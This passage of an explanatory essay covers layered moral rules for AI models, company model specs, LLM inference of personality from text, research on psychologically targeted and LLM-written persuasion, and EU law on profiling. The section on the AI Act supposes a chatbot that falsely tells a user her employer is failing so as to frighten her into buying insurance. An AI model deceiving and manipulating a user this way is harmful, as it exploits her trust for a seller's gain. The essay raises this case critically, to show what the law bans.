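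In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) suggest taking that rule from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Their paper reviews 281 studies and gives the idea only a few sentences. The bottom layer would be a "moral floor" of constraints against serious harm, deception and coercion, drawn from Gert's account of common morality. Local norms would form the next layer, and each user's values the top one.

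Gert's own list has ten rules, including rules against causing pain, deceiving people and depriving them of freedom, and rules to obey the law and do one's duty. He allows an exception only if an impartial, rational person could accept everyone in the same situation knowing that they may break the rule. Martin could reply that obeying his father is his duty. But by Gert's test, he would have to accept that any family may openly confine an adult daughter, including families whose beliefs he rejects.

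The proposals give different answers depending on what exactly Martin asks for.

| Martin's request | Kirk and colleagues | Kazeev and Phan | Dönmez and Falenska |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest letter asking Lena to stay | Allowed, unless a company restricts it | Allowed, as a legitimate trade-off | Allowed |
| A plan to stop paying her rent unless she obeys | Depends on the company if it is lawful | Allowed if lawful, unless a further safety limit applies | Depends on whether it amounts to coercion |
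| A plan to hide her passport and tell her it is lost | Forbidden if clearly illegal; otherwise depends on the company | The model can't write the lie; hiding the passport depends on the law | Forbidden as deception and coercion |

All of them permit the letter, and they should. Martin may sincerely believe that his family will suffer if Lena leaves, and she can read his reasons and go anyway. A good answer would still mention that he could lose his relationship with Lena by pressuring her, and might ask what their father is afraid of.

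Gert's rules deal best with the passport, because Lena's protection doesn't depend on the country she lives in. The rent is the hardest request. Martin is free to stop giving his sister money, but he would be using the money to control a decision that belongs to her. None of the proposals settles this, and a more detailed list of rules probably wouldn't either. The UNESCO principles that Shen and colleagues used would also favour Lena's freedom. They have the backing of 194 member states, although the researchers acknowledge that critics can object that the principles carry liberal democratic values.

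### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

The two companies' published rules resemble the tiers of Kirk and colleagues. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A relatively small set of hard rules, most of them prohibitions, applies to both developers and users. For example, the model shouldn't help anyone build a bomb. A larger set of defaults can be overridden. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should normally do so despite a default policy against abuse. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, lists preventing serious harm to users "or others" among the company's goals, which would cover someone in Lena's position.

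The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also combines a few absolute limits with adjustable defaults. Claude must never help build biological weapons, for example, whatever its instructions. Users can ask it for harsh criticism or crude language, and businesses that build on Claude can change more of its behaviour than users can. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and encourage only the kind of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

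Absolute limits like these are meant for extreme cases. Most of what Martin might ask for is far less extreme, so the answer would depend on the model's judgement about harm to Lena.

A service built on the Michigan design would probably put Ruth's profile in its own instructions to the model, and OpenAI's rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's. If she then wrote that security shouldn't count this time, the model might give her stored scores priority over her request. The service would need to state in its instructions that she can overrule her profile.

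## Inferring profiles and using them to persuade

Ruth can overrule her profile only if she knows it exists. A company could skip the questionnaire, have a language model guess her values from things she has written, and use that profile to sell her something instead of advising her.

### Guessing traits from text

Most research on this kind of guessing concerns the Big Five traits, not values. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, studied 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 status updates in batches of twenty, had the models rate every batch on the five traits, and averaged the ratings.

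GPT-3.5's guesses correlated with users' own scores at 0.27 and GPT-4's at 0.31, about as well as those of programs trained specially for the task. The models achieved much of this accuracy with a single batch of twenty updates. Facebook friends also rated 68 of the users, and their ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30. The friends answered only ten questions, so they probably knew the users better than this correlation suggests.

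Both models are long out of date, and chatbots can now ask questions as well as read. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash ask 33 people 20 open questions, such as where they would like to travel and why, and follow up on their answers. Scores based on these conversations correlated with scores from a standard questionnaire, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Participants thought the two sets of scores were equally accurate. But most participants were young and educated, and because there were only 33 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

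The accuracy of a model's guesses also depends on the purpose of the conversation. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, describe an experiment with 600 Americans in which GPT-4's guesses correlated with people's scores at about 0.45 when the chatbot set out to assess them. The guesses were worst when it acted as a neutral assistant, which is how most people use a chatbot. In another study they review, GPT-4's guesses from interviews with 102 people were mostly unrelated to the questionnaire scores. In their own tests, neither GPT-4 nor any of four small open models could reliably tell from a text whether its author had a given trait. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but none of these experiments included them.

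Values may be harder to guess than traits because people often don't mention what they care about, like the man in Yun and colleagues' study who never brought up national security. A company also can't simply convert traits into values. Agreeableness correlates with benevolence at 0.61, so a guess that correlates with agreeableness at 0.3 would correlate with benevolence at about 0.18, unless the text also contained other clues to benevolence.

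### What a correlation of 0.3 means

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the differences between people.

Suppose a model reads Ruth's posts and places her one standard deviation above average on some trait. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of her real score is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, and there is a 62% chance that she is above average. That is too uncertain to justify a career recommendation.

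An advertiser can still use it. An insurer with a list of a million people might want to reach the most anxious tenth. If it picks the 100,000 people with the highest guessed scores, about 21% of them will belong to that tenth, compared with 10% if it picked at random. The insurer will still be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it picks, but a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing, whereas bad advice about a job could do Ruth serious harm.

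### The Facebook experiments of 2017

The best-known test of advertising matched to personality is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues (2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected people who had liked certain pages, such as those especially popular with extraverts. The study's three campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people.

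The first campaign showed about 3.1 million women advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and some for introverts. Advertisements that matched a woman's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, but not to more clicks. There were only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached. In the second campaign, matching advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31% compared with mismatched ones. Only the third campaign used a standard advertisement as the comparison. Among introverts, an advertisement for a puzzle game written for them got about 30% more clicks and 20% more installations than the standard one.

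Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these were not properly randomised experiments. Facebook shows each advertisement to the people it expects to respond, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different people. Some of the difference in sales may therefore come from who saw each version. Matz's team replied that this was highly unlikely to explain the results. The objection makes the exact percentages unreliable, though the effect may still be real.

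Meta's current testing tool still has this problem. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues explain in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that the tool divides an audience into separate groups, but Meta's algorithm then chooses whom to reach within each group. They used the tool to run advertisements written by language models for women, men, young adults and older adults in Britain. Tailoring didn't significantly raise engagement, and for some groups certain kinds of tailoring lowered it. The test was small (each version ran for three days on €20 a day) and used age and gender, not psychological profiles.

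### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychological targeting famous. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and that it held four or five thousand pieces of data on each.

Cambridge Analytica obtained personal data improperly. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan built a personality quiz app that a few hundred thousand Facebook users installed, and the app also collected data about their friends, who had not consented. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

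There is much less evidence that the company used personality profiles to change votes. Its executives told the *New York Times* in 2017 that they had not used psychological profiling in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The British data protection regulator, which seized the company's files, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of the company's own staff doubted their accuracy. The regulator also found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum, although researchers still often cite it as an example of the company's work. Nobody has published a controlled test of the company's advertisements, so we can't quantify their effect.

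### Messages written by language models

Language models removed one practical obstacle to personalised persuasion, the expense of writing a different message for every type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits or moral foundations. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were significant in the expected direction.

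Most of these experiments compared messages written for different types of people. An extravert might see one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people. If she prefers the first, it may have attracted her, or the second may have put her off. The researchers acknowledge that they can separate these explanations only in their last experiment, which also included generic advertisements.

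In that experiment, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personality scores the team already had. Each advertisement targeted only the trait on which the person was most unusual, because ChatGPT tended to write one sentence per trait when given a whole profile. Among people judging their first advertisement for a weekend in Rome, those who saw a tailored version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. Tailoring advertisements for sneakers made no significant difference to either measure. The researchers suggest this is because a holiday offers more to personalise.

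Participants only reported what they would pay, which can differ from what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they donated.

### Does matching beat a good generic message?

Political experiments have mostly found little or no benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used GPT-4 to write short messages on four policy issues. Some people read a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, others read one tailored to false details, and others read the best generic message the model could write. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages in two American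 experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on education with 1,819.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on demographic and political details. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with appeals for charitable donations aimed at particular demographic groups.

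| Experiment | Basis of tailoring | Tailored message compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One personality trait | 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Opinions moved 4.83 points, against 6.20 for generic (not a significant difference) |
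| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and beliefs | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, in some cases with demographics | 0.43 points more change on a 100-point scale |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Demographics | More donations in one experiment, not in the other |

In politics, matching seems to add very little to a good generic message. Messages written under Hackenburg and colleagues' basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.34 points, and the 0.43-point gain from personalisation is about a twentieth of that. No method of personalisation they tried added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues could detect only differences of two points or more, so they may have missed an effect this small.

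Studies conflict partly because they use different comparisons. In both donation experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages based on false details moved opinion by only 3.12 points, about half as much as generic ones. An experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore find a larger effect than one that compares them with generic ones. This applies to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which 440 and then 804 people rated ten real Facebook advertisements and found them more persuasive when the advertisements suited their own level of openness.

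The most widely quoted result comes from an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time. The often repeated figure of 81% higher odds is the same result, since odds of 1.81 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%. Neither figure measures the benefit of personal information, because both compare GPT-4 with human debaters rather than with GPT-4 without that information.

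The kind of information used to tailor a message may also matter. Demographics are a poor guide to a person's values, so a message based on them may not fit the reader. Critics suggested that better methods might work, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their experiment hadn't ruled this out. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments with language models give everybody the same kind of message, so there is still little evidence on tailoring.

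None of these experiments used PVQ scores. The nearest test is probably the "moral reframing" instruction in the British study, which had the model fit its argument to the listener's moral values. It did worse than the basic instruction, but the model had to work out those values during the conversation. A measured profile might help more, especially for a choice as personal as Ruth's.

Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, over two points more than the basic instruction did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and over a third of one model's effect remained after a month. So although keeping Ruth's profile secret would protect her privacy, a chatbot that knows nothing about her could still persuade her.

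These experiments mostly held the goal fixed and changed the wording. A company with Ruth's profile could also use it to decide what to sell her and when to bring it up. If Ruth and Daniel both asked about leaving their jobs, a chatbot could mention income insurance to her and a business course to him, and neither suggestion would need especially clever wording. This use of a profile may be more profitable, and experiments on wording don't measure it.

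### Consent, disclosure and editing

Poole and Jahanbakhsh believe responsible use requires informed consent that users can withdraw, whether a service measures values with a questionnaire or infers them from behaviour. They argue that changes to the method can't remove the risk of persuasion, because the same ability to fit a person's values serves both personalisation and persuasion. Protection therefore has to come from how a company runs its service.

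Consent to advice shouldn't count as consent to advertising. Ruth might happily fill in the PVQ to get better career advice but object strongly to an insurer using her answers. Withdrawing consent should also have a real effect. This is fairly simple in the Michigan design, because the service can delete her scores and stop adding them to the prompt. It is harder if the company has trained a shared model on her answers or passed her profile to someone else.

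Telling people that content is tailored does little to weaken its effect. In one experiment, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements and others that it had also written them for different personalities. Neither notice significantly changed the effect of matching advertisements to personality.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) tested a more direct warning. Participants saw real political advertisements that did or didn't match their level of openness. Half of the matching ones had a pop-up warning participants that they might be targeted. Participants rated the advertisements' persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

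| Participants | Mismatched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

On average, the warning removed less than a quarter of the advantage. Some participants may even have taken it as a sign that the advertisement suited them. But participants knew that the researchers were using answers they had given earlier, which is less alarming than learning that a company has inferred their profile. The warning might also have made people less likely to click on or share the advertisement, but the experiments didn't measure this.

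Disclosure is still worth having, because without it Ruth can't object to the profile, correct it or complain to a regulator. A useful notice would give a specific reason she could disagree with, such as "We recommended staying partly because your answers put security first", rather than just "this content is personalised".

Letting users see and edit their profile deals with mistakes better than a notice does. If the profile is inferred, the service should also show which messages led to each conclusion. If Ruth deletes a line about anxiety, the service has to record the deletion, or the model may infer the same thing again from her next message. Editing also achieves little if the company keeps a second profile for advertisers. Di Cursi and colleagues suggest running such analysis on the user's device, so that the data never reach the company.

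Matz and colleagues point out a further problem for regulators: when every message is written for one person, an outsider can hardly reconstruct what people saw. The company could keep records for inspectors, but those would be another store of sensitive data.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences, interests and behaviour. A value profile built from Ruth's answers or messages fits this definition. The company must have a legal basis for making the profile and must tell her what it is for. She can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the profile deleted. She also has an absolute right to stop its use for direct marketing.

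Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent, which Ruth must be able to withdraw at any time, as easily as she gave it.

The GDPR doesn't define philosophical beliefs, so it's uncertain whether every value profile reveals them. A score for stimulation alone probably doesn't. But one of the PVQ's tradition items mentions the customs of a religion, and scores for tradition and universalism give some indication of political views. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 even if they reveal something sensitive only by inference. A careful company would therefore treat the whole profile as sensitive and ask for explicit consent.

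Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It probably doesn't cover career advice, because Ruth makes the decision herself. It could well apply if an insurer automatically refused her a policy based on an inferred profile.

Two other EU laws limit advertising directly. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, even with the user's consent. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an online platform. A separate regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, bans using such profiling to target political advertisements online.

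The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, is narrow. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems that distort behaviour in this way even if the company did not intend them to.

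An honest insurance advertisement written for cautious people would almost certainly be legal under this article, and the act's preamble accepts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. A chatbot that falsely told Ruth her employer was failing, because her profile showed that this would frighten her into buying a policy she couldn't afford, might well break it. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A strong need for security isn't one of these vulnerabilities, but deep debt could count as part of a person's economic situation.

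The European Commission proposed amendments to both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, so a developer should check the current consolidated texts before launching a service. The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. That rule doesn't require providers to tell Ruth that her value profile shaped the reply, so she would have to rely on her GDPR rights to find out.
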